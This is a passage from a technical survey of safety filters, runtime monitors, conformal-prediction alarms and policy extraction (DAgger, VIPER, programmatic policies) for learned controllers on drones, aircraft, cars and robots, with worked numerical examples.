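
| Task | Penalty for interventions | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, success dropped sharply without the filter, although the penalty reduced the drop. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did equally well with or without the filter. On the pendulum, agents succeeded every time in all four conditions. Whether an agent became dependent on the filter also varied with the random seed.

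An agent can depend on the filter even if its success rate barely changes without it. In another 2D docking test, which used a safe region computed in advance, agents trained without a penalty docked in 85 per cent of runs with the filter and 83 per cent without it. But without the filter, they broke the speed limits on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Agents trained with the penalty broke them on about one step in 565.

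Agents depended most on the filter when the training method credited them with the filter's action instead of their own. On the pendulum, agents trained this way with PPO lasted the full 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. They seldom experienced the consequences of their own mistakes, so they had little opportunity to learn from them.

Simplex filters with a precomputed safe region produced the most reliable agents. Barrier filters led agents to dock earlier in training, but they earned less reward in the end. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to Simplex intervening late, which lets an agent explore more of the safe region by itself. As in the drone experiment, gentler corrections did not produce better learning.

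Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations were consistently among the best. They committed violations during training, which is acceptable in a simulator. This suggests that a designer with a good simulator should probably add the filter after training, and that filtering during training is mainly useful when the agent learns on real hardware.

In other tasks, the agent benefits from having the filter throughout. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy chooses both an action and how long to wait before the next update, and longer waits reduce communication. Training without the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a simulated drone. The filter apparently makes longer waits safe enough to learn. In another version, with a fixed interval, the filter overrode the pendulum policy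 on 80.6 per cent of steps, so most of the control came from the backup.

### Filters on aircraft and robots

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter jet lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system the US Air Force had introduced less than two years earlier, took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

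Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the pilot takes the place of the learned policy. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, and colleagues report a reliability of 98 per cent.

Its designers took great care to avoid unnecessary interventions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Preventing collisions is third in the list of requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a component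 it relies on has failed. Pilots can also switch it off, and one predicted that most would do so after a single false alarm.

A backup system that is 98 per cent reliable is useful only if the main controller seldom needs it. If a pilot is on course to hit the ground once in 100,000 flight hours and the system fails in 2 per cent of such cases, a crash occurs about once in 5 million hours. A policy that relies on its filter for most of its actions would soon reach a case where the filter fails. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that a filter should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

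They also see Simplex as a realistic way to certify learned controllers. Commercial aviation requires evidence of safety for any failure more likely than once in a billion flight hours, which nobody can provide for a large neural network by testing alone. Simplex lets engineers concentrate the evidence on the backup controller and the switching rule. ASTM has published a standard for using this design in unmanned aircraft.

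Evidence from robots with learned policies is more limited. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) observes that earlier demonstrations often involved small or nearly linear systems operating well away from their limits. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on learning with hard safety guarantees, but few concerned complex systems or real hardware. One exception used set-based reachability to correct the actions of a physical F1TENTH model racing car. Barrier filters also protect the robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory where researchers can control a swarm of robots remotely.

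### Delays, caution and handing back control

Real systems need more allowances than the braking example included so far. Suppose the policy accelerates at 3 m/s² until the filter acts. The table adds one allowance per row and shows how far from the wall the filter has to intervene at 10 m/s:

| Allowance | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None, with immediate braking at 5 m/s² | 10.0 m |
| 0.1 seconds between checks | 11.6 m |
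| Sensor readings that are 0.1 seconds old | 13.3 m |
| Brakes that take 0.2 seconds to respond | 15.4 m |
| Braking at only 4 m/s² | 18.2 m |

Each allowance is reasonable by itself, but together they almost double the distance. A car that keeps that distance may hardly be able to move in heavy traffic. If the designer omits an allowance to improve performance, the proof no longer covers the real car.

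High dimension also makes filters more cautious. For a complex system, the designer usually has to use a simple shape inside the true safe region, and the filter treats everything outside this shape as dangerous. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which develops a filter for AI-assisted motor racing, describes building filters for complex systems with many variables as computationally challenging. Simulating a backup controller avoids the need to precompute a large region, but the filter then treats a state as safe only if that particular controller succeeds from it.

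The filter also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. The simplest rule returns it as soon as the proposed action passes the check, which can cause abrupt switching. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 11.6 metres from the wall, just under the 11.624-metre limit. The filter brakes for 0.1 seconds, which slows the car to 9.5 m/s, and the policy's next action passes the check. The policy accelerates for 0.1 seconds, and the filter then has to brake for almost two seconds, until the car has nearly stopped. This is safe according to the model, but it is uncomfortable for passengers and wears the brakes.

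*Physical AI* (2026) says that rules for returning control must preserve safety without causing excessive switching. One solution is a latch, which keeps the backup controller in charge until the system has some extra margin. If the latch requires an extra half metre, the filter in this example keeps braking until the car has slowed to 6.5 m/s. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

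A latch doesn't change the policy, however. If the policy keeps accelerating towards the wall, it will trigger the filter again soon after it regains control. Some systems therefore return control only after a human operator has looked into the problem.

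## Monitors that raise an alarm without intervening

Shields and backup controllers need a safe action to fall back on and a model for verifying that the action is safe. Designers often have neither for a robot that folds laundry or a car driving among pedestrians. They can still attach a monitor, which watches the run and reports problems without changing the agent's actions. Some monitors need no model of the environment.

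### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Runtime verification checks a run against a formal specification while the run is in progress. The designer writes the property in temporal logic, and a program turns it into an automaton, much as for a shield. After each step, the automaton outputs one of three verdicts, which Bollig (2026) defines in *Runtime Verification*. The verdict is "violated" if every possible continuation breaks the property, "satisfied" if every continuation fulfils it, and "undecided" if both outcomes remain possible.

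One rule can produce all three. Suppose a drone must stay on the ground until it receives clearance, and clearance must eventually come:

| What the monitor has seen | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The drone is waiting, with no clearance yet | undecided |
| Clearance arrives while the drone is on the ground | satisfied |
| The drone takes off without clearance | violated |

The last two verdicts are permanent, because nothing that happens later can change them.

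Many properties allow only one of the two verdicts. A monitor for "the drone never flies above 120 metres" can report a violation at the first reading of 121 metres, but it can never report success, because the drone might still climb later. It stays undecided for as long as the drone keeps within the limit. If a model of the drone shows that it cannot take off again after landing and locking its rotors, the monitor can report success at that point.

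For some properties, a monitor without a model cannot reach a verdict from any finite run. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. However many visits the monitor has counted, the drone may or may not come back. The same problem arises with "every request eventually gets an answer". Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, cites a test of 97 formulas selected from a collection of common software specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor reached no verdict on any run.

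Fischer's own monitor instead provisionally assumes that the transitions seen so far are the only ones. It models the system as a Markov chain with finitely many states, in which every possible transition has at least some known probability, say 0.1. If a drone keeps circling through the same few cells, one of which is the charging station, the monitor predicts that it will go on visiting the station. The monitor calculates its confidence by comparing how likely the observed record is under this assumption and under the best alternative. Once the drone has left every cell 50 times by known routes, a chain with one more exit from some cell, taken with probability 0.1, makes the record about 190 times less likely (1/0.9⁵⁰). The prediction may be wrong for a while, but Fischer proves that it eventually becomes correct and that the confidence then grows without limit.

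Adding a deadline is simpler where one makes sense. If every request must get an answer within ten seconds, the monitor can report a violation as soon as one request has waited longer, though it can still never report success. The monitor can also need a lot of memory. According to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though reading each new step of the run takes only a table lookup.

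A monitor can also miss a fault because its sensors don't register it. Bollig gives examples in which a faulty run always looks like a healthy one, so no monitor can detect the fault. In another example, every fault eventually shows, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. A correct monitor for that system may still raise the alarm too late to be useful.

### A score for how close the run came

Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities and time limits, and gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. The score can distinguish a drone that clears a tower by ten metres from one that clears it by ten centimetres, whereas a yes-or-no verdict would be the same for both.

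Suppose that for four seconds a drone must stay at least 5 metres from every building, and at some point in that time it must come within 3 metres of its landing pad:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest building (m) | 12 | 9 | 6.5 | 7 | 10 |
| Margin above 5 m | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Distance to the pad (m) | 30 | 21 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Margin below 3 m | −27 | −18 | −9 | −2 | 1 |

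"Always" takes the smallest margin, 1.5. "At some point" takes the largest, 1. "And" takes the smaller of the two results, so the score is 1. The drone would still have met the specification if every distance had been off by less than a metre. If one requirement is in metres and another in metres per second, the score is harder to interpret because it depends on the choice of units.

After three seconds, the verdict on this flight is still undecided because the drone has not reached the pad. Collisions are a worse problem because the monitor reports "violated" only when the drone is already too close to the building, and an operator would like to know earlier.

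### Turning a forecast into a bound

A predictive monitor forecasts the rest of the run and scores the forecast. The forecast usually comes from a neural network, so it has no guarantee of its own. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) add a guarantee in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next error.

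The designer collects 99 runs that played no part in training the predictor. For each one, a program feeds the predictor the first part of the run, computes the predicted score, and subtracts the score that the run really achieved. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic. For k runs and an accepted error rate δ, the safety margin is the p-th smallest error, where

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.

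With 99 runs and a 5 per cent error rate, p = 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres. If the predicted score of a new flight is 1.5, the lower bound on the true score is 0.7 and the monitor raises no alarm. If the predicted score is 0.6, the bound is −0.2 and the monitor raises an alarm.

If the new run comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the chance that it is among the 95 smallest is 95 per cent. This proof holds for any predictor, although a bad one produces a large margin and many alarms. With fewer than 19 runs, p is larger than k and there is no finite margin at the 5 per cent level. An error rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 runs.

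The 95 per cent is an average over runs like the calibration runs. If 5 per cent of flights take place in gusty weather, the bound may fail on all of them and hold on every calm flight without contradicting the theorem, so a pilot who can see that it is gusty should not rely on the bound. The 95 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration runs, a particular set will usually give a true coverage between 90 and 98 per cent.

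The guarantee may be uninformative when failures are rare. The theorem implies that at most 5 per cent of all runs are both cleared by the monitor and end in a violation. If only one run in 1,000 fails, a monitor that clears every run also meets this bound. To learn anything about missed failures, the designer has to either set δ well below the failure rate, which takes thousands of runs, or calibrate on runs that failed.

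Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and an error rate of 5 per cent, and the bound held in 96 of 100 test runs. They also tested two lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA. With 200 calibration runs, the bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. The monitor wrongly cleared one of the 200 CARLA test runs.

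Another version bounds the predicted state at every future step and takes the worst score within those bounds. This shows which part of the specification is at risk of being violated, and when. But the allowed error rate must be divided among the steps. Over 200 steps, each gets 0.025 per cent, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. That was possible for the aircraft but not in CARLA, where data are slow to collect because the simulator runs in real time.

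### When the policy changes or someone acts on the alarm

The proof requires the new run and the old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Retraining the policy breaks this assumption. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car and a pedestrian. Data on how people cross in front of a slow car do not show what they do when the car accelerates. Fresh data lead to a new margin, which changes the car's plan, which in turn changes how pedestrians behave.

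Acting on a forecast can invalidate it, as when an operator predicts congestion on a network link and reroutes traffic (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025). A monitor's calibration applies until its first intervention, because up to that point the run unfolds exactly as it would have without the monitor. Afterwards, the system may be in a state that no calibration run reached. The operator also can't tell whether the run would have failed without the intervention, and so has no error to recalibrate with.

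There are several repairs, and each needs to know something about the change.

Calibration runs can be reweighted to match a new policy. If the new policy takes the narrow route twice as often as the old one, runs on that route can count double. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the necessary weights are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly in high-dimensional problems. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that when the policy keeps learning, each new policy depends on data that earlier ones produced, so the runs are no longer independent. Simple weights do not correct for this dependence.

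In a method Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the monitor becomes more cautious each time its bound fails and slightly less cautious each time it holds. With a 5 per cent target, one failure raises the monitor's caution as much as 19 successes lower it. This works even if the environment changes adversarially, but it controls only the long-run average failure rate. The bound could fail 50 times in a row during one storm and still have a failure rate of 5 per cent over 1,000 runs.

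**Allowing for a bounded shift.** Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, assume a limit ε on the distance between the old and new distributions. If ε is the largest amount by which the probability of any event may change, the rank becomes

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

With 99 runs, an error rate of 5 per cent and a shift of 3 percentage points, the monitor must use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. A shift of 5 points would require the 100th smallest of 99 errors, so no finite margin exists. So if the new policy does something in 5 per cent of runs that the old one never did, this method cannot support a 5 per cent guarantee.

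In Zhao and colleagues' test, simulated F-16 flights had random altitude errors with a standard deviation of 3 feet during calibration and 3.5 feet during testing. This small increase in noise was enough to break the ordinary guarantee, and only the robust version, with ε set to 0.142, reached the target of 80 per cent coverage. The robust version's weakness is that ε is seldom known in advance, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as a setting that the designer chooses.

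Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead assume a limit on how strongly pedestrians respond to a change in the car's controls. Suppose data under the current plan show that pedestrians stay within 1.2 metres of their predicted path with the required probability. The new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s², and each 1 m/s² of change can shift a pedestrian by at most 0.8 metres. The car then plans with a radius of 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 metres, drives, collects new data and repeats the calculation. If the first radius is safe, the guarantee carries over from each plan to the next. The assumption is plausible for a pedestrian who gradually slows down, but less so for one who jumps back once the car seems too fast.

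The guarantee sought in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies only once the predictor and the behaviour it provokes have settled, so it does not cover the period before then.

### Unfamiliar inputs and failing robots

Much of the recent work on alarms concerns robots that pick up, move and assemble things. Their policies are large networks that turn camera images, and often a written instruction, into short sequences of movements. Most learn by imitating human demonstrations rather than from rewards, but they have no stronger safety guarantees than other networks. Writing an STL formula for "the robot is about to drop the cup" is nearly impossible, so these monitors look for signs of trouble in the policy's inputs and outputs.

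The obvious sign is an unfamiliar input. A detector that relies on it alone will raise an alarm at every new tablecloth, even if the robot copes perfectly well. FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore requires two signs at once:

- **Unfamiliar observations.** A small network learns to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, using observations from successful runs. On familiar scenes the copy is accurate. On new ones it is not, and the size of the discrepancy serves as the score.
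- **Uncertain actions.** The policy generates a batch of possible movements for the same observation, and the monitor measures their entropy, or how widely they scatter. Variance would be misleading, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right produces very different movements without being confused.

The monitor sums each score over a short time window, so one odd image does not trigger an alarm. The thresholds come from conformal prediction on a few successful runs, and they vary during a run because both scores do.

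Römer and colleagues tested FIPER in five simulated and real environments and report that it was more accurate than earlier detectors and raised alarms sooner. The formal guarantee limits only the share of successful runs with a false alarm. The calibration uses no failed runs, so there is no bound on the share of failures that the monitor misses. FIPER also requires two signs to raise an alarm, so it misses a robot that confidently does the wrong thing in a strange scene, which shows only one of them.

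Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), covers part of this gap. One component checks whether successive plans contradict each other. Another shows video of the robot to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and asks whether the robot is making progress on its task. This can catch a robot that acts consistently but makes no progress. Römer and colleagues object that such models are slow and detect an error only once it is visible.

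Other detectors learn directly from failures. *SAFE* (2025) labels recorded runs as successes or failures and trains a detector that should also work on tasks outside its training data. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates the detector on deliberately perturbed situations to address changed conditions.

It is hard to tell how much warning these detectors give. A detector that raised an alarm in the first second of every run would have the longest lead time, and a label of "failed" for the whole run would not show that the alarm came too early. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers reviewed each recording frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went off course, for example by missing the object or getting stuck. They then scored the detector at each moment of the run, which penalises alarms that come too early or too late. Even this measure does not show whether an alarm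 came in time to help, because the robot's visible mistake may come well after the last point at which a correction was possible.

### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs. In 100,000 runs, the numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
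| Runs that would fail | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Runs that would succeed | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Of the 5,090 alarms, 95 (about 2 per cent) are real, so an operator who investigates every alarm will find about 53 false alarms for each real failure. Silence is more informative, since only about one silent run in 19,000 fails.

Improving the detection rate barely helps, because 98 per cent of alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every failure. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to below 0.1 per cent, and a conformal threshold at that level requires more than 1,000 successful calibration runs. "A few successful rollouts" are enough for a laboratory demonstration, where failures are common. If the robot fails in one run out of five, 83 per cent of the same monitor's alarms are real.

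The false-alarm rate also has to be defined per run. A monitor that checks 100 times per run, with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check, would raise a false alarm in more than 99 per cent of successful runs. FIPER avoids this by calibrating its threshold as a band that a successful run should stay within from start to finish.

### What an alarm needs in order to prevent harm

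An alarm prevents a failure only if a person or a controller can respond, and the response still works from the state the system has reached by then. If a monitor detects 95 per cent of failures but half of its alarms come too late, fewer than half of the failures can be prevented. Two seconds' warning may be enough for an automatic pull-up, but probably not for a supervisor watching ten robots. Because many alarms are false, the response must also cause little enough disruption and danger to be repeated. Stopping a robot arm loses a few seconds of work, but stopping a car on a motorway creates a new danger.

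Where a backup controller exists, the monitor should forecast when the system will leave the region in which the backup works, not when it will crash. A statistical monitor can then support a guarantee for the whole run. Suppose it checks the system 100 times, each time predicting whether the system will stay in the backup's region until the next check. If each check has an error rate of 0.05 per cent, the chance that any of them wrongly clears the system is at most 5 per cent. The backup takes over at the first alarm and keeps control until the end of the run. The probability of an accident is then at most 5 per cent, provided the run starts inside the region and the backup's own safety proof holds.

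This takes at least 1,999 calibration runs with the same policy in the same environment. With exactly 1,999, the margin at each check is the largest error in the set. The backup also has to keep control until the run ends. If it returns control to the policy, the policy continues from a state that the calibration runs do not represent, and the 5 per cent figure no longer applies to the rest of the run.

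## Extracting a decision tree, program or state machine from a neural policy

Policy extraction, unlike shielding and monitoring, replaces the trained network (the oracle) with a decision tree, short program or state machine that imitates it. Fitting a tree to labelled examples is routine, but choosing the examples is harder because a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next.

### Why a copy drifts off course

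The simplest method is to run the oracle, record every state together with the oracle's action, and train the copy on these pairs. Suppose that a copy of a drone's policy picks the wrong action in one out of every 1,000 states that the oracle visits. That sounds harmless, but one wrong turn can take the drone into a street that the oracle never flew down. The training data contain no examples from that street, so the copy's next action is little better than a guess, and another mistake takes the drone further away. In the worst case, the copy is wrong at every step after its first mistake:

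| Steps per flight | Average mistakes if the copy recovers at once | Average mistakes if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

Doubling the length of the flight almost quadruples the number of mistakes in the last column. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the general result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a copy errs with probability ε in the states the oracle visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps, and in some problems the number does grow with the square of T.

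Collecting more runs from the oracle doesn't help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human player. The kart kept falling off the track however many laps the player added, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a controller trained this way to imitate a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so the data had no example of Mario standing right next to an obstacle.

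### Collecting examples from the copy's own runs

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. The copy chooses the states and the oracle supplies the actions:

1. Run the oracle, record its states and actions, and train a first copy on them.
2. Run the copy and record the states that it visits.
3. Ask the oracle which action it would take in each of these states.
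4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the copy that does best in validation.

If the drone strays into an unfamiliar street, the next copy learns from the oracle's answers there how to get back. On the floating track, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

Early copies can waste data by spending whole runs in states that a better copy would never reach, so the program can let the oracle take some of the actions at first. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a copy trained by halving the oracle's share of actions each round moved Mario 3,030 units per stage on average, against 2,980 for a copy trained with the oracle acting only in the first round. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, so neither copy came close to finishing every stage.

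With enough rounds, and a training method that meets certain conditions, DAgger finds a copy whose extra cost compared with the oracle is at most

u · T · ε + a constant.

Here ε is the lowest error rate that any policy of the chosen kind achieves on all the collected states, and u is the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards. When the oracle can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But if one wrong action can destroy the drone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for plain copying.

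A neural oracle suits DAgger because it can label millions of states, which no human would do. But early copies of the policy crash, so they have to run in a simulator. The oracle must also choose good actions in states that only a bad copy reaches, and its training may have included few such states. DAgger's bound doesn't account for the oracle's mistakes there, because it compares the copy only with the oracle.

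### VIPER line by line

DAgger gives equal weight to all disagreements with the oracle, although some are harmless and others cause the agent to fail. A neural oracle often comes with a Q-function, which Bastani and colleagues' VIPER algorithm uses to identify the examples that matter. VIPER takes as input the environment, the oracle and its Q-function, the number of rounds N, and the number of runs per round M.

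1. Start with an empty dataset D and make the oracle the current policy.
2. Run the current policy M times. Pair each state it visits with the oracle's action there.
3. Add these pairs to D.
4. Draw a new training set D′ from D, picking each pair with a probability proportional to the weight of its state.
5. Train a decision tree on D′ and make it the current policy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until N rounds are complete, then return the tree that did best in validation.

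Only step 4 goes beyond DAgger. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a),

the price of the worst single departure from the oracle.

Take a drone in two kinds of state. In open air, the oracle steers east, and the worst action costs a small detour: V is 8 and the lowest Q is 7.9, so the weight is 0.1. Beside a building, the oracle steers north, and steering east would hit the wall: V is 8 and the lowest Q is −2, so the weight is 10. The program is 100 times as likely to draw a given pair of the second kind. Suppose D contains 10,000 pairs:

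| | Pairs in D | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of D | Expected share of D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open air | 9,900 | 0.1 | 990 | 99% | 49.7% |
| Beside a building | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 50.3% |

A tree with a single leaf that always steers east agrees with the oracle on 99 per cent of D, but it crashes into the first building. It agrees on only about half of D′, so the learning algorithm can gain a lot of accuracy by using its first split to separate states near a building from those in open air. A small tree then chooses correctly near buildings, where the choice matters most, and its remaining errors are in open air.

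Bastani and colleagues construct an environment where agreement with the oracle ranks two policies in the wrong order. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the oracle goes left to the end, then moves down to collect a large reward. The right-hand end gives a slightly smaller one. A copy that always goes left matches the oracle at every step except the last but earns nothing, while a copy that always goes right differs from it at nearly every step and earns almost the full reward.

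The weight has its own weakness, because it depends on the worst action rather than the one the tree would take by mistake. If the drone beside the building could also steer north-west with almost no loss of reward, VIPER would still give the state a weight of 10, and the tree might use splits to separate north from north-west.

When a training method produces no Q-function, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability with which the oracle picks each action. If an oracle chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the gap between the logarithms is about 0.4. With probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, it is about 6.9. The gap measures how strongly the network prefers one action over the other, which is only a stand-in for how serious a mistake would be. If the network gives both actions similar probabilities in a state beside a building, that state gets a low weight, however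 serious a mistake there would be.

### What the performance bound covers

The reward that a copy loses equals the sum of the gaps V(s) − Q(s, a) for its actions, averaged over its own runs. If the copy acts for the first t steps and the oracle for the rest, handing the copy one more step lowers the expected reward by the average gap at that step. Handing over all T steps one at a time therefore lowers it by the sum of these gaps.

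From this, Bastani and colleagues derive a bound for a version of the method that they call Q-DAgger. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the copies earns at least

(the oracle's reward) − T · ε − a nearly constant term,

where ε is now the smallest average error that any policy of the chosen kind achieves on the collected states when each error counts by its weight. The factor u has disappeared. Suppose a copy disagrees with the oracle on 1 per cent of the steps in a 1,000-step flight, always in open air, and the worst possible mistake costs 10. Apart from the constant, DAgger's bound allows a loss of 10 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 100, whereas the weighted bound allows 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

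The proof requires a convex loss function, one without misleading local minima, so that training can find the best policy for the data so far. Decision trees have no such loss, so VIPER trains them with CART, a standard algorithm that adds whichever split looks best at the moment and never revises it. Bastani and colleagues call this step a heuristic. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with T², where T is the number of steps in a run. For 1,000 steps, T² is a million, while VIPER's Pong tree took 80 rounds of ten runs each. The bound supports weighting the data, but it guarantees nothing about any tree that VIPER has produced.

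VIPER and DAgger also need to keep querying the oracle throughout extraction. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) use stored runs instead. They train a linear policy to stay close to the oracle, giving more weight to actions that strongly affect the reward. Their motivating case is financial trading, where buying or not buying usually makes little difference and most of the profit comes from a few large price moves. They report that their method can beat plain imitation in trading.

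But their guarantee is weak. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the largest difference between the two policies in any state. The penalty's coefficient is 495,000 when the discount factor is 0.99. If each reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing if a deterministic copy differs from a deterministic oracle in even one state. Stored runs also contain only states that the oracle visited, so the problem of drift returns.

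### How large the 2018 trees were

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on the Atari game Pong, in which the score runs from −21 to 21. The oracle played from images and scored a perfect 21. The trees received a few symbolic features instead, such as the position and velocity of the ball. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
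| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Weighting made the tree needed for a perfect score of 21 about ten times smaller. Both methods needed much larger trees to gain the last point, and VIPER used six times as many nodes to score 21 as to score 20. Presumably the remaining losses came from many unusual situations, each of which required its own branches.

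On cart-pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, a tree with three nodes (one test and two actions) got a perfect score. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, only 4 per cent below the network's 4,189. Nobody can read a tree of that size, and larger trees also take longer to verify. The same robustness check took more than ten times as long for the DAgger tree for Pong as for VIPER's.

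### Programs that fill in a template

Policies that imitate a neural network are most often decision trees. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 17 papers that use trees, nine that use graphs (including state machines) and five that use programs. A program can do arithmetic on past readings, which an ordinary tree cannot, but there are so many possible programs that searching for a suitable one requires guidance.

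In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), the designer supplies a sketch, which is a grammar that restricts the form of the program. The sketch for a simulated racing car allows any number of if-then-else branches, each ending in a PID controller, a common type of controller that computes its output from the current error, the sum of recent errors and the rate at which the readings change. The sketch does not specify the conditions, the sensors or any of the numbers.

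The search fills these in with the help of a trained network:

1. The network drives a lap. The search looks for several programs that imitate it well and starts from the one that earns the most reward.
2. The current program drives a lap, and the network labels the states that it meets, as in DAgger.
3. The search lists programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, fits their numbers, and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's on all the recorded states.
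4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops improving.

Searching directly for a high reward works badly because a tiny change to a program can ruin a whole lap. Distance from the network is a smoother target. One program found in this way controls the accelerator:

acceleration = 3.97 · e + 0.01 · (sum of the last five e) + 48.79 · (previous engine speed − current engine speed),

where e is the target engine speed minus the current one. The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors.

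| Driver | Lap time on CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time on Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 54.27 s | 1 min 49.66 s |
| Program | 1 min 1.56 s | 2 min 38.87 s |
| Program found without the network's help | 2 min 7.09 s | none within 12 hours |
| Program found without states from its own laps | none within 12 hours | none within 12 hours |

The last row shows how much drift matters. When the search used only states from the network's laps, it never found a program that could finish the race.

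The program was 13 per cent slower than the network on the easier track and 45 per cent slower on the harder one. But on four tracks that neither had been trained on, the network crashed every time and the program completed every race. Verma and colleagues think a well-designed sketch discourages overfitting. This is plausible because the sketch builds in engineers' decades of experience with PID controllers, but the result therefore depends on someone knowing in advance what a good program looks like.

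A network trained without regard to the sketch may behave in ways that no program that fits the sketch can imitate. PROPEL (Verma, Le and others, 2019) therefore alternates between training a network and searching for a program. It starts from a program and adds a network that corrects the program's actions. Gradient steps on the network raise the reward of the combination. The algorithm then searches for a program that imitates the combination, a step called projection, and starts again from that program. Each search has to make up only the small difference between the previous program and the combination. In three continuous-control tasks, PROPEL outperformed earlier methods for learning programs.

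*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) combines projection with DAgger's growing dataset and a simple local search. On a pendulum swing-up task, the resulting programs performed almost as well as the policies they imitated.

### State machines for networks with memory

Some networks carry a memory, stored as a long list of numbers, from one step to the next, for instance to infer a ball's direction from successive images. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2019) convert such a network into a finite state machine. They train one small network to compress the memory into a code with few possible values and another to compress each observation in the same way. They then run the policy, record in a table which memory code follows each pair of memory and observation codes, and use a standard algorithm to merge equivalent rows.

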